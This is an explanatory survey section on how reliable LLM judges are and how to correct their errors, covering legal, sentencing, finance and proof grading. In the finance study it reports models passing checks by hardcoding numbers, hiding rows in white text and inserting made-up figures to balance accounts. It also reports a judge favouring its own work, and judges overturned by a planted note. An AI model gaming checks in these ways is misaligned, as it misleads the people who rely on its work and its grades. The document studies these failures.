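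### Checking a legal answer point by point

A model grader can check each statement in an answer instead of giving one verdict on the whole. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review a colleague's work. The lawyers said they compare the answer with the contract piece by piece, then look for anything important it leaves out.

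LeMAJ copies this procedure for questions about contracts. A language model splits the answer into self-contained statements, which the researchers call *Legal Data Points*, and labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It then adds any important point that the answer omitted and labels it missing. It does this from the contract alone and needs no answer key. Simple formulas turn the labels into scores:

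correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect)

precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant)

recall = correct / (correct + missing)

In one of the researchers' examples, someone asks about a contract's payment terms. The answer makes two correct points and one irrelevant one, but omits that the supplier may suspend its services if payment is late. Its correctness score is 1 because nothing in it is false. Its precision and recall are both 2/3, so the relevance score, which combines them, is also 2/3.

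The researchers compared LeMAJ with an off-the-shelf judge that scored each answer as a whole. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the difference came from the method and not from the model. These are the correlations with lawyers' scores for correctness:

| | Whole-answer judge | LeMAJ |
|---|---|---|
| **Company's own contracts** | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| **Contracts from LegalBench, a public dataset** | 0.02 | 0.70 |

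LeMAJ did much better on both sets, but 0.26 is still low. Part of the reason is that more than 90% of the company's answers were fully correct, so the correlation depends on how the judge scores the few bad ones. LeMAJ's correctness score matched the lawyers' on 95% of these answers, but a judge that called every answer correct would have matched on over 90%. For the public contracts, the researchers added 20 answers that they had deliberately made wrong or partly wrong. Such mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones, which could help explain the 0.70.

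Labelling separate points also helped human graders agree. When two lawyers graded 150 whole answers on a five-point scale, they gave the same correctness score 77% of the time. When they labelled the points in each answer separately, their scores matched 88% of the time. Enguehard and colleagues attribute the gain to the shared division into points, though some of it probably came from the simpler choice. Two lawyers who disagree about whether an answer deserves a 4 or a 5 may both find that it contains no false statement.

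Agreement about relevance rose only from 53% to 54%. Splitting an answer into points makes it clearer what each lawyer is judging, but lawyers can still disagree about how much a client needs to know.

Point-by-point checking also relies on the judge to find any exception that an answer omits. An answer might state a general rule accurately but leave out an exception from another part of the contract. Every statement in the answer would then be correct, so the judge could flag the problem only by using the "missing" label. A judge biased towards applying the usual rule without exceptions may never check the contract for one.

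### GPT-4o and Chinese sentencing

Sometimes a judge model seems to lack any knowledge of the relevant law. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict prison terms in Chinese criminal cases. During training, a judge model rewarded it for correctly listing the facts that affect a sentence, such as the amount stolen, a confession or the victim's forgiveness.

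To choose a model grader they could trust, the researchers had three legal experts rate the lists for 200 cases from 1 to 10. The experts' combined ratings correlated at 0.59 with those of Qwen3-32B, 0.45 with DeepSeek-V3's and 0.32 with GPT-4o's. The experts' ratings correlated with one another at 0.64, so Qwen3-32B looks almost as good as an expert.

That comparison flatters it, because a combined rating contains less random error than one person's. If 0.64 is the average correlation between pairs of experts, a fourth expert should correlate with the average of the other three at about:

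(0.64 × √3) / √(1 + 2 × 0.64) ≈ 0.73

Qwen3-32B was therefore the best of the three judges but still some way short of an expert.

The researchers suggest that GPT-4o did worse "possibly because it has less exposure to Chinese legal corpora". Local knowledge matters in these cases. Under Chinese law, fraud involving a "large" amount carries up to three years in prison, and fraud involving a "huge" amount carries three to ten. In Hunan province, 50,000 yuan counts as huge. A model that had never read the province's guidelines couldn't work out that threshold by common sense and would have to guess.

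But the study didn't test the suggestion, and some of its evidence fits it poorly. DeepSeek-V3 also comes from a Chinese company and is far larger than Qwen3-32B, yet its score is about halfway between those of the other two models. The judge's task also depended less on the law than one might expect. It had to decide whether the facts of the case supported each item on the list, and an item such as whether the defendant confessed mostly requires careful reading.

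The gap may have other causes. Qwen3-32B may have interpreted the lists better because a model from the same family wrote them. The prompt allowed "reasonable inference" but not speculation, and the models may have applied this distinction differently. GPT-4o may also have given nearly every list a similar score, as it did with the three Polish judgments, which would lower its correlation however accurate it was on Chinese law.

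Giving GPT-4o the relevant sentencing guidelines with each case would test whether it disagrees with the experts because it lacks knowledge. If so, its agreement with them should rise, especially in cases that depend on a local threshold.

### Judging a financial analyst's spreadsheet

In finance, the work to be graded may be a spreadsheet with thousands of connected cells. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) contains 25 tasks of this kind. One is to work out whether a private equity firm could profitably buy the games company Electronic Arts, mostly with borrowed money. The solver must find the company's accounts, forecast its earnings, schedule the debt repayments and calculate the investors' return. Experts attempted ten of the tasks and needed an average of 18 hours for each.

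A finance professional wrote a detailed rubric for each type of task, with 5 to 11 categories. It takes off more marks for mistakes that would take longer to fix. It also starts with a check that rejects unusable work, such as a spreadsheet that contains only typed-in numbers and no formulas. Experts then graded ten tasks by hand, which took more than 50 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the model judge, with tools for reading spreadsheets and looking up company filings, and graded the models' work on all 25 tasks:

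| Work by | Experts' average, 10 tasks | Sonnet 4.6's average, 25 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Human experts** | 77.2% | not graded |
| **GPT-5.4** | 70.9% | 87.5% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 61.8% | 83.0% |

The two columns cover different sets of tasks, so the gaps of 17 and 21 points are only rough estimates of how much the judge inflated scores. But Krumdick and colleagues compared its grades directly with the experts' and found that it consistently overrated the models' work, even with the rubric. It gave its own work 84.0%, more than it gave Opus, and the researchers report significant bias when it graded itself.

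The generosity matters because some of this work was unusable. The experts thought that six of Opus's ten spreadsheets would be quicker to rebuild than to repair, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and one of the human experts'. Many of the faults were hard to see. The models replaced formulas with fixed numbers, so the spreadsheets looked complete but didn't update when someone changed an assumption. One model built about 88 hidden rows, with some of the text in white, to imitate a standard spreadsheet function.

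The rubric greatly improved the judge's ability to tell better work from worse. The correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' was 0.20 without the rubric and 0.62 with it. Squaring these figures shows that the share of the variation in the experts' scores that the judge's scores account for rose from 4% to 38%.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of expert criteria. Without the rubric, the judge used a rough scoring guide written by someone with no financial training. With the rubric, it received an expert's criteria one category at a time, so part of the gain may have come from dividing up the work, as in LeMAJ. The experts graded only ten tasks, with at most three spreadsheets for each, so both correlations are very uncertain. If they were calculated from the 20 spreadsheets that models produced, the 95% confidence interval around 0.62 is about 0.25 to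 0.83.

The result fits more than one explanation of the judge's errors. The rubric may have supplied professional standards that Sonnet hadn't learned, or made it apply standards that it had learned but wouldn't have checked. The rubric also left less room for judgement about what counts as good work, which experts could disagree about too. Asking Sonnet to list the features of a sound buyout spreadsheet before showing it the rubric would help distinguish these explanations.

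### Marking proofs

A mathematical proof written for human readers leaves out steps that the reader can fill in, and a grader must decide which omissions are acceptable. Experts can therefore disagree about a proof, even though agreement should be easier when each step either follows or doesn't.

In *QEDBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade mathematical proofs, human graders passed 67.7% of the proofs. A model that passed every proof would therefore agree with them about two thirds of the time. Results varied between models, and the same model could be too lenient in one branch of mathematics and too strict in another.

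Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Suppose a model grades 100 proofs in each of two branches of mathematics, and people would pass 68 in each. If the model passes 80 in one branch and 56 in the other, its overall pass rate matches theirs, even though at least 24 of its verdicts are wrong. Raising or lowering its cut-off would improve its grading in one branch and worsen it in the other. Such errors are also hard to explain by one general preference, such as for fluent proofs, unless that preference works differently in each branch.

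Some apparent errors come from how graders record their verdicts. An August 2026 study of cheap proof judges found 121 disagreements in 1,000, and the grading scale accounted for some of them. For example, two graders might find the same small gap in a proof but score it 6 and 5 on a seven-point scale. If the pass mark is 6, they disagree about whether the proof is acceptable, although they agree about the mathematics. A yes-or-no scale can cause the opposite problem, because graders who both think a proof is nearly right must still accept or reject it.

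A comparison of a model with university teaching assistants found that they also disagreed because the model took off marks for missing steps that the course allowed students to skip. Whether a student may use a standard theorem without proving it depends on what the class has already covered. A grader who doesn't know the course can't tell this from the proof alone, and a professor from another university might have deducted the same marks.

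The model applied its usual standard for a complete proof to a course with different rules. This could reflect a commonsense prior, but the model may instead have lacked information about those rules. If so, adding a list of permitted omissions to the prompt should solve the problem.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every statement has an exact meaning and every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program then checks each step. Law and finance mostly lack this kind of evaluator. The program works much like the theorem prover that researchers have used to judge syllogisms, except that it checks a proof someone else has supplied.

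If a proof checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Neither persuasive writing nor the reputation of the proof's author can influence the result, and there is no need to measure how often two experts would agree about the steps. A proof checker is therefore better than any panel of human or model judges at determining whether the argument is valid.

The checker can't tell whether the formal statement is the one that people care about. Suppose a problem asks for infinitely many whole-number solutions to this equation:

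x³ + y³ + z³ = w³

The person who posed the problem wants interesting solutions to x³ + y³ + z³ = w³, such as 3³ + 4³ + 5³ = 6³. But if the formal version doesn't exclude trivial solutions, choosing y = −x and w = z satisfies the equation for every x and z. Lean would correctly accept this proof and leave the original problem unsolved. A formal statement can also be vacuously true. For example, every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes.

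People can also misread a formal statement if they assume that familiar symbols have their usual meanings. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, because that number system has no negatives, and dividing by zero gives 0 by convention. Models made this kind of mistake when Thimmaiah and colleagues gave ordinary symbols new meanings, so a model that checks whether a formal statement matches the original problem could make it too.

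Checking the statement is still much less work than checking the proof. A proof may run to thousands of lines, while the statement may take only a few, plus the definitions it depends on, so an expert can concentrate on those. The expert should also check which axioms the proof uses, since someone could have assumed the difficult part as an axiom, but Lean can list them automatically.

A formal proof is less helpful for grading a student. Somebody has to translate the student's prose into formal language, and a language model that does this may fill a gap or correct a mistake. The checker would then approve the repaired proof, and the student would get full marks for a wrong argument. A failed translation doesn't show that the student made a mistake, because the translator may have been unable to supply the details. The checker also can't decide how many marks a nearly correct proof deserves,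 or whether the explanation is clear.

Simpler automatic checks have a similar weakness. In a company's accounts, assets must equal debts plus the owners' share, which a spreadsheet can test. Krumdick and colleagues found that models sometimes passed this test by inserting implausible, made-up figures that made the two sides match.

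## How judge errors change scores and rankings, and what reduces them

Few people read an LLM judge's individual grades. Most people compare systems by their pass rates, the share of each system's answers that the judge passed. Some wrong grades cancel out in these rates, but others can put the worse system first.

### From wrong grades to a wrong score

Three numbers determine the pass rate that a judge will report. The true rate, p, is the share of the system's answers that are right. The judge passes a share s of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones, where f is the false-pass rate. Right answers that pass make up s × p of the total, and wrong answers that pass make up f × (1 − p). Adding them gives the measured pass rate, q:

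q = s p + f (1 − p)

Suppose that system A is right 70% of the time and system B 60%, and that the judge passes 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones from either system:

A: q = (0.9 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.69

B: q = (0.9 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.62

Both scores are slightly off, but A still comes first. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows why:

difference in scores = (s − f) × (difference in true rates)

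As long as s and f are the same for both systems and s is larger than f, the judge can shrink the gap, here from 10 points to 7, but can't reverse it. If s and f are equal, every system gets the same score. The medical model that passed every failed diagnosis in *CLExEval* would therefore be useless as a judge if it also passed every correct one.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, human reviewers checked a judge's grades on GPT-4o's answers. The reviewers passed 72.0% of the answers, while the judge passed 62.1%. The judge gave a lower score because it was stricter, passing 85% of the answers the reviewers considered right and 3% of those they considered wrong. It tended to fail correct answers that left out detail.

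The two kinds of error can also cancel out. This happens when the right answers that the judge fails, (1 − s) × p, equal the wrong answers that it passes, f × (1 − p). Solving for p gives:

p = f / (f + 1 − s)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers (s = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3). The judge's score is correct for a system that is right 75% of the time, too high for a weaker system and too low for a stronger one.

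### When the errors differ between systems

Now suppose that A is good at noticing exceptions, so its right answers often look odd, while B's mistakes tend to follow the usual pattern and look plausible. A judge with a commonsense prior might then treat the two systems differently:

| | True rate | Right answers passed (s) | Wrong answers passed (f) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, same errors for both** | 70% | 90% | 20% | 69% |
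| **B, same errors for both** | 60% | 90% | 20% | 62% |
| **A, judge with a prior** | 70% | 75% | 10% | 55.5% |
| **B, judge with a prior** | 60% | 95% | 30% | 69% |

With the prior, the judge scores B 13.5 points above A, although A is 10 points better. Percentage agreement would hardly reveal the problem, because if both systems gave the same number of answers, the judge's grades would be right 86.5% of the time without the prior and 82% with it. A prior distorts a ranking most when it affects the systems differently, which seems likely when one handles exceptions better than the other.

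These numbers are invented, but judges' errors do differ between real systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured s − f, a quantity that statisticians call Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. Two judges graded answers to university-level questions by two small models:

| Judge and subject | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
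|---|---|---|
| **Mistral Large, mathematics** | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| **Gemma 4 31B, mathematics** | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| **Mistral Large, biology** | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| **Gemma 4 31B, biology** | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but it did much better with Qwen's. The differences were smaller in mathematics, but they still reversed the ranking because the two models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. Mistral Large's grades put the weaker model 4.6 points ahead. Fiedler did not investigate why the judges found one model's answers harder to grade, so the results are evidence that such differences exist, but not that commonsense priors cause them.

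### Working back to the true rate

Anyone who knows s and f can recover the true rate by rearranging the formula for q:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the first example, A's true rate is (0.69 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.70 and B's is (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.60. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that this formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

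In practice, researchers have to estimate s and f by asking experts to mark some of the answers that the judge has graded. Using one estimate for every system can make a ranking error worse. With the judge that has a prior, pooling the two systems' answers gives an s of 0.84 and an f of 0.21. Correcting both scores with these averages gives 54% for A and 76% for B, which increases B's false lead from 13.5 points to about 21.

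Fiedler found the same problem in simulations and in the biology data, where a shared correction ranked the weaker model first with high confidence. He recommends first checking whether J is similar across systems, but warns that similarity isn't enough to justify a shared correction. A shared correction fails in the invented example even though J is 0.65 for both A and B. The judge is stricter with both A's right answers and its wrong ones, which leaves J the same. Using each system's own s and f recovers the true rates of 70% and 60%, so researchers should compare s and f separately.

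### Finding the cause of an error

The correction needs no explanation of the judge's mistakes, but fixing the judge does. Suppose a patient has type 2 diabetes and severe kidney disease. Doctors often start people with this kind of diabetes on metformin, but not people whose kidneys work this badly. A candidate answer correctly advises against metformin, and the judge fails it. Four checks can help explain the grade:

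- **Change one fact.** Give the patient healthy kidneys and ask the judge to grade the same advice again. The advice is now wrong, so the grade should be different. If the judge fails both versions, the kidney disease had no visible effect on its grade.
- **Ask the judge the question directly.** If it knows that people with severe kidney disease shouldn't take metformin, the error isn't simply missing knowledge. A prior becomes more likely, although the judge might also have misread the case or the rubric.
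- **Supply the knowledge.** Add the relevant guideline to the prompt. If the judge couldn't answer the direct question but now grades correctly, it probably lacked the fact. If it already knew the fact, the guideline may have worked as a reminder.
- **Measure expert-expert agreement.** If two specialists also give the answer different grades, the criterion may be unclear or disputed.

A guideline can also make the judge too cautious, so researchers should include it in the prompt for the patient with healthy kidneys as well. They need to run the checks on many cases and repeat some of the grading, because a judge can change its verdict by chance.

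Human raters agree with each other more on some datasets than on others, which affects how to interpret a judge's disagreement with them. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 answers and their ratings correlated at 0.967 on average, so inconsistent human ratings were unlikely to be the main reason the judges disagreed with them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared its best judge with people on two datasets. On one, the judge's kappa was 0.75 and the human kappa was 0.92, so some of the judge's disagreements were real errors. On the other, the judge reached 0.62 and people only 0.56, so much of the judge's remaining disagreement may come from inconsistent labels.

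The first check is the least common in research on judges, according to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. Most studies make changes that shouldn't matter, such as reordering the answers, and count how often the verdict moves. A judge that gave every answer the same grade would pass that test perfectly. The researchers argue that a valid judge must also change its verdict when the thing it is supposed to measure changes. They therefore report two numbers together:

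S = share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes

Researchers tested whether seven judges could tell when a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. A meaningful edit might widen the claim by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins", or make it more certain by deleting "may". Without knowing which version had been edited, three people decided whether the edited version claimed more than the evidence allowed. The researchers asked the judges for graded scores and set each judge's cut-off so that at least 90% of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged.

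On average, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, with an R of 56%, and Llama 4 Scout did worst, with 9%. The judges detected a stronger quantifier, such as "all" instead of "some", 45% of the time, a removed condition 38% of the time, and a removed hedge 21% of the time.

The result for conditions is worrying for specialised fields, where advice is often right only under stated conditions. But the study doesn't show that priors caused the failures. The researchers didn't check separately whether the judges understood the changes, and a judge may recognise a small change but rate it as too minor to alter the score. The abstract says that asking for accuracy has opposite effects on the two kinds of edit, but the researchers did not run that experiment.

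Chen and colleagues also question the benchmarks used to choose judges. They trained simple programs to predict the preferred answer from surface features such as length and punctuation. On benchmarks with paired answers, the programs were right 55% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On RewardBench, one of the most popular benchmarks, always choosing the shorter answer is right about 60% of the time. A high score on RewardBench is therefore only modest evidence that a judge will recognise a correct exception.

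### Reasoning before the verdict

Letting a judge reason is one of the cheapest remedies, and it does well on ordinary benchmarks. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared it with other methods on RewardBench, using three small Qwen3 models. These are the results for the largest, with 4 billion parameters, averaged over the benchmark's four categories:

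| Method | Accuracy | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| **Repeated votes** | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| **Seven worked examples** | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| **Rubric** | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| **Reference answer** | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| **Reasoning** | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference answers, and the cost shown probably excludes the cost of writing them. Reasoning helped most on the benchmark's reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 77% to 96%. It helped less on safety, where a detailed rubric scored 95% and reasoning scored 88%. Safety grading depends on a policy about when to refuse a request, and a judge can't work out that policy by reasoning, just as it can't work out a local tax threshold or a hospital's protocol.

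Jayarao and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant details changed the judge's verdicts. They swapped the order of the answers, lengthened the worse one, or added a claim that 90% of people preferred it. In every test, the verdict stayed the same more often with reasoning. Reasoning raised consistency from 83% to 91% when the order was swapped. None of these tests involved a commonsense prior.

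In tests, reasoning has had mixed effects on how much models rely on their priors. It greatly reduced belief bias on syllogisms, but it made GPT-4o worse at following some of the swapped answer keys in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

### Rubrics, answer keys and other guidance

Guidance can supply knowledge that a judge lacks and tell it which details matter. Expert criteria raised a judge's correlation with experts on financial spreadsheets, and checking legal answers point by point also helped. But guidance can also introduce errors. For example, GPT-5.4 applied a rubric meant for a different version of a question.

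Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, studied this problem with 1,056 pairs of answers from 12 kinds of task. Each pair had a better and a worse answer. A language model then rewrote the worse answer to borrow features from the reference answer, with instructions not to change its meaning. The judges scored each answer separately, with and without the reference, and these are the shares of pairs that they ranked correctly:

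| Judge | Ordinary pairs, no reference | Ordinary pairs, reference | Altered pairs, no reference | Altered pairs, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 67.5% | 70.6% | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 69.2% | 74.0% | 59.7% | 58.1% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 72.3% | 72.9% | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| **o4-mini** | 73.6% | 76.3% | 64.9% | 63.9% |

The reference answer improved accuracy on ordinary pairs and lowered it slightly on altered ones, where only DeepSeek-R1 lost more than two points. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the rewriting, which lowered it by about 8 to 11 points even when the judges had no reference. The rewritten answers may only have looked better, or some may actually have improved. It is worth checking that a judge isn't rewarding resemblance to the reference, though these results give little reason to remove it.

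In a second experiment, Li and colleagues tested for specific biases in harder tasks. The closest to a commonsense prior is *stereotype amplification*, in which background information brings out a stereotype the judge already has. The researchers rewrote role-playing dialogues so that a character behaved in a stereotypical way that didn't fit the scene, then counted how often the score rose by at least a set amount. The effect was modest, although the paper reports it as strong. The share of scores that rose by that amount was 15% without the rewriting and 17% with it for GPT-4o-mini, and 13% and 20% for DeepSeek-R1.

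The judges' bias toward the reference was much stronger. When researchers rewrote the dialogues to follow the reference even where it didn't suit the situation, DeepSeek-R1's share rose from 13% to 43%.

Long rubrics also seem to overload judges. Li and colleagues planted up to 20 problems in a dialogue, each breaking a different criterion. When a judge checked every criterion at once, it reported no more than about 15 problems. Checking one criterion at a time removed that limit, but the judge then reported one or two problems in dialogues that had none. Tests of this method therefore need to include some flawless answers to catch false reports.

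### Judges with special training

Training a model to be a judge does not reliably make it better than a strong general model. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds on four benchmarks. Skywork-Critic-70B, a model trained as a judge, beat the general Llama-3.3-70B on three of the four. But a version of DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model of about the same size, beat Skywork on three of the four. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences in content, the reasoning model scored 85% and Skywork 75%.

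Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general models and five specialised ones on tasks such as spotting harmful advice. They conclude that most specialised models are too limited to serve as general judges. This is unsurprising because four of the five were safety filters, which use fixed labels such as "safe" and "unsafe". One person wrote all the human labels, so the study can't show how the models compare with a second human grader.

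A little training on a particular kind of material looks more promising. Qian and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on records of discussions among several models, then adapted it to each benchmark with 200 to 500 labelled examples from related datasets. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 3.5 points, for example from 74.5% to 77.9% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objective answers. These benchmarks don't cover professional fields, but Qwen3-8B's agreement with physicians also improved after it was trained on physicians' verdicts in *ClinConsensus*.

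None of these studies tested whether the training weakened a commonsense prior. A few hundred examples may contain too few exceptions to teach a judge much about them. If 5% of cases are exceptions, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15, and a judge could do well on the rest by learning the usual pattern more thoroughly. Training on minimal pairs would be a better test, because the usual pattern would be wrong in half of the examples.

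### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges' verdicts reduces errors that each makes independently, such as a misread sentence. It doesn't help if they all expect the same wrong answer. Researchers can measure the problem by recording whether each judge was right or wrong on each item, and then calculating ρ, the average correlation between the judges' errors. A panel of n judges is then worth about this many independent ones:

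effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Adding judges of the same kind wouldn't have helped much. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited panel with this correlation would be worth only about 2.6 independent judges. Two other studies found similar limits:

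| Study | Judges | Effective judges |
|---|---|---|
| ***Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*** | 9 | 2.2 |
| ***SynthAVE* (2026), on product descriptions** | 21 | 2.6 |
| ***Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026)** | 10 | 3.5 |

Mixing judges from different developers reduces shared errors somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The panel also did better than any one of its members, so a panel can help even when its effective number of judges is small. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors.

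Shared commonsense priors could produce this pattern, since developers train their models on much of the same text. Difficult items, ambiguous questions and mistakes in the answer key could also produce it, because they affect every judge at once. None of the three studies separated these causes.

Asking one judge several times helps even less. Yang and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.94 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 model on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. Five votes raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Even that small gain is odd, because combining five independent votes from a judge that is right 46.3% of the time should lower its accuracy to 43%. Juries' results on LLMBar are better evidence that correlation matters. A formula using the measured correlation predicted their accuracy to within 0.8 points in the typical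 case, while one that assumed independence missed by 7.8.

When the judges on a panel disagree, that is still a useful sign that a person should check the answer. Unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, especially in cases where the usual answer is wrong.

### Judges that gather their own evidence

Some judges can run code, query a database or open files before giving a verdict. These checks should help against a misleading expectation, because the judge can see what happened. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they protect judges from a misleading note.

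Four judges assessed whether AI agents had completed tasks such as fixing software or moving records between databases. Automatic checks had established the right verdicts. Each judge assessed every task three times without a note and three times with one, and the researchers took the majority verdict from each set of three. The note said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work, and it gave the opposite of the judge's own verdict. On some tasks, adding the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct.

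The judges often had the evidence they needed. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the work because the expert had supposedly found it incomplete. Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models classify the harmful changes. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the four judges. In 67% to 75% of the harmful changes by the two Claude judges, the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred, as in the database case. The smaller open-weight judges more often stopped looking too early or invented evidence.

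A note stating that an error was present swayed Claude Sonnet 4.6 far more than one asking it to check for an error. Even a hesitant remark from someone who had only skimmed the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts. The Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer, but the correlations are only about 0.2, and difficult tasks may lead to both longer investigations and less certain verdicts.

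The most effective of four remedies was a single instruction to treat earlier reviews as unreliable and decide from the evidence:

| Remedy, with Sonnet 4.6 | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 18% | 30% |
| **Instruction to ignore earlier reviews** | 5% | 12% |
| **Guidance learned from past verdicts** | 8% | 13% |
| **Requirement to cite evidence** | 16% | 19% |
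| **Second check of failing verdicts** | 16% | 29% |

The instruction also removed most of the cases where the note had corrected a mistake. The researchers judged that only about a third of those corrections came from better investigation, so some of this loss is harmless. They wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it might work less well against a different kind.

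This experiment tested deference to an authority rather than a commonsense prior. When an error comes from a prior, the prompt contains no suspicious sentence for the judge to ignore. Gathering evidence might still help, for example if a model judging legal answers looks up the current statute instead of relying on the version it remembers. But the results suggest that a judge may find the right evidence and fail to use it, so tests of judges with tools should check both steps.

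### Statistical correction from expert marks

Statistical correction can work whatever causes the errors, including a prior, because it uses experts' marks for some of the answers. The simplest version, the Rogan–Gladen formula, needs many of these marks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues calculate that about 200 can narrow the 95% confidence interval to less than 10 percentage points in a case where the judge passes 30% of all answers and 30% of wrong ones. The corrected pass rate in that case is zero, and the interval's width excludes the part below zero.

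For a better system, the interval is wider. If the judge has graded a very large number of answers, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from s and f. Their formula then reduces to:

variance of p ≈ [(1 − p)² f (1 − f) / m₀ + p² s (1 − s) / m₁] / (s − f)²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers that experts have marked. System A from the first example has a true rate of 70%, an s of 0.9 and an f of 0.2. With 100 marked answers of each kind, the margin of error for its corrected score is about 6.8 points either way. If the experts had marked 200 random answers and ignored the judge, it would have been 6.4 points. The correction therefore saves no expert work for a single system. It saves work when the same s and f apply to many systems, but a prior can make s and f differ between systems.

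Other methods use the experts' marks directly and the judge's grades as extra information. Fiedler found that one of these, prediction-powered inference, held up better than Rogan–Gladen when the judge was poor. Its estimate is:

estimate = (experts' pass rate on marked answers) + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on marked answers)

Suppose experts pass 67% of 200 answers from system A, while the judge passes 66% of those 200 and 69% of the full set. The 200 answers seem slightly worse than average, so the estimate should rise. The weight λ reflects how closely the judge's verdicts follow the experts', and about 0.7 would suit this judge. The estimate is then 67 + 0.7 × 3, or about 69%. The margin of error falls to about 4.6 points, which experts alone could achieve by marking about 385 answers.

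Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the true rate, s and f together. They use the experts' marks to rule out implausible values of s and f, which helps most when there are few marks. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping answers by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. A 30% reduction in mean squared error makes the typical error about 16% smaller.

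Choosing which answers people mark can also save money. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with people's. It draws 20 random subsets of the answers and has other language models score all the answers. It then picks the subset on which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them across all the answers, and people mark only that subset. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% compared with random selection, or the number of human marks needed by 32.5%. On one medical dataset, the researchers estimate a saving of about $1,042.

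*Metric Match* works if disagreement between models predicts disagreement between the judge and people well. Shared priors would weaken that link, because all the models might give the same wrong grade. A subset could then look representative while containing too few of the exceptions that the judge gets wrong.

Researchers worried about exceptions can instead sample them deliberately. If 5% of cases are exceptions, 200 random marks will include about 10 of them, too few to measure a separate error rate. Experts could mark 100 ordinary cases and 100 exceptions, estimate the true rate in each group, and combine the two using their real shares:

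p = 0.95 × (rate on ordinary cases) + 0.05 × (rate on exceptions)

The overall estimate becomes somewhat less precise because the experts mark fewer ordinary cases, but a good average no longer hides a serious failure on exceptions. Someone, preferably an expert, first has to identify the exceptions, since a judge with a commonsense prior may not recognise them.

Even a perfect correction applies only to the total score. It can account for a judge marking 25% of a system's correct answers as wrong, but it can't identify which ones. The corrected total may be enough to choose between two systems, but it doesn't help a student whose correct answer the judge marked as wrong.
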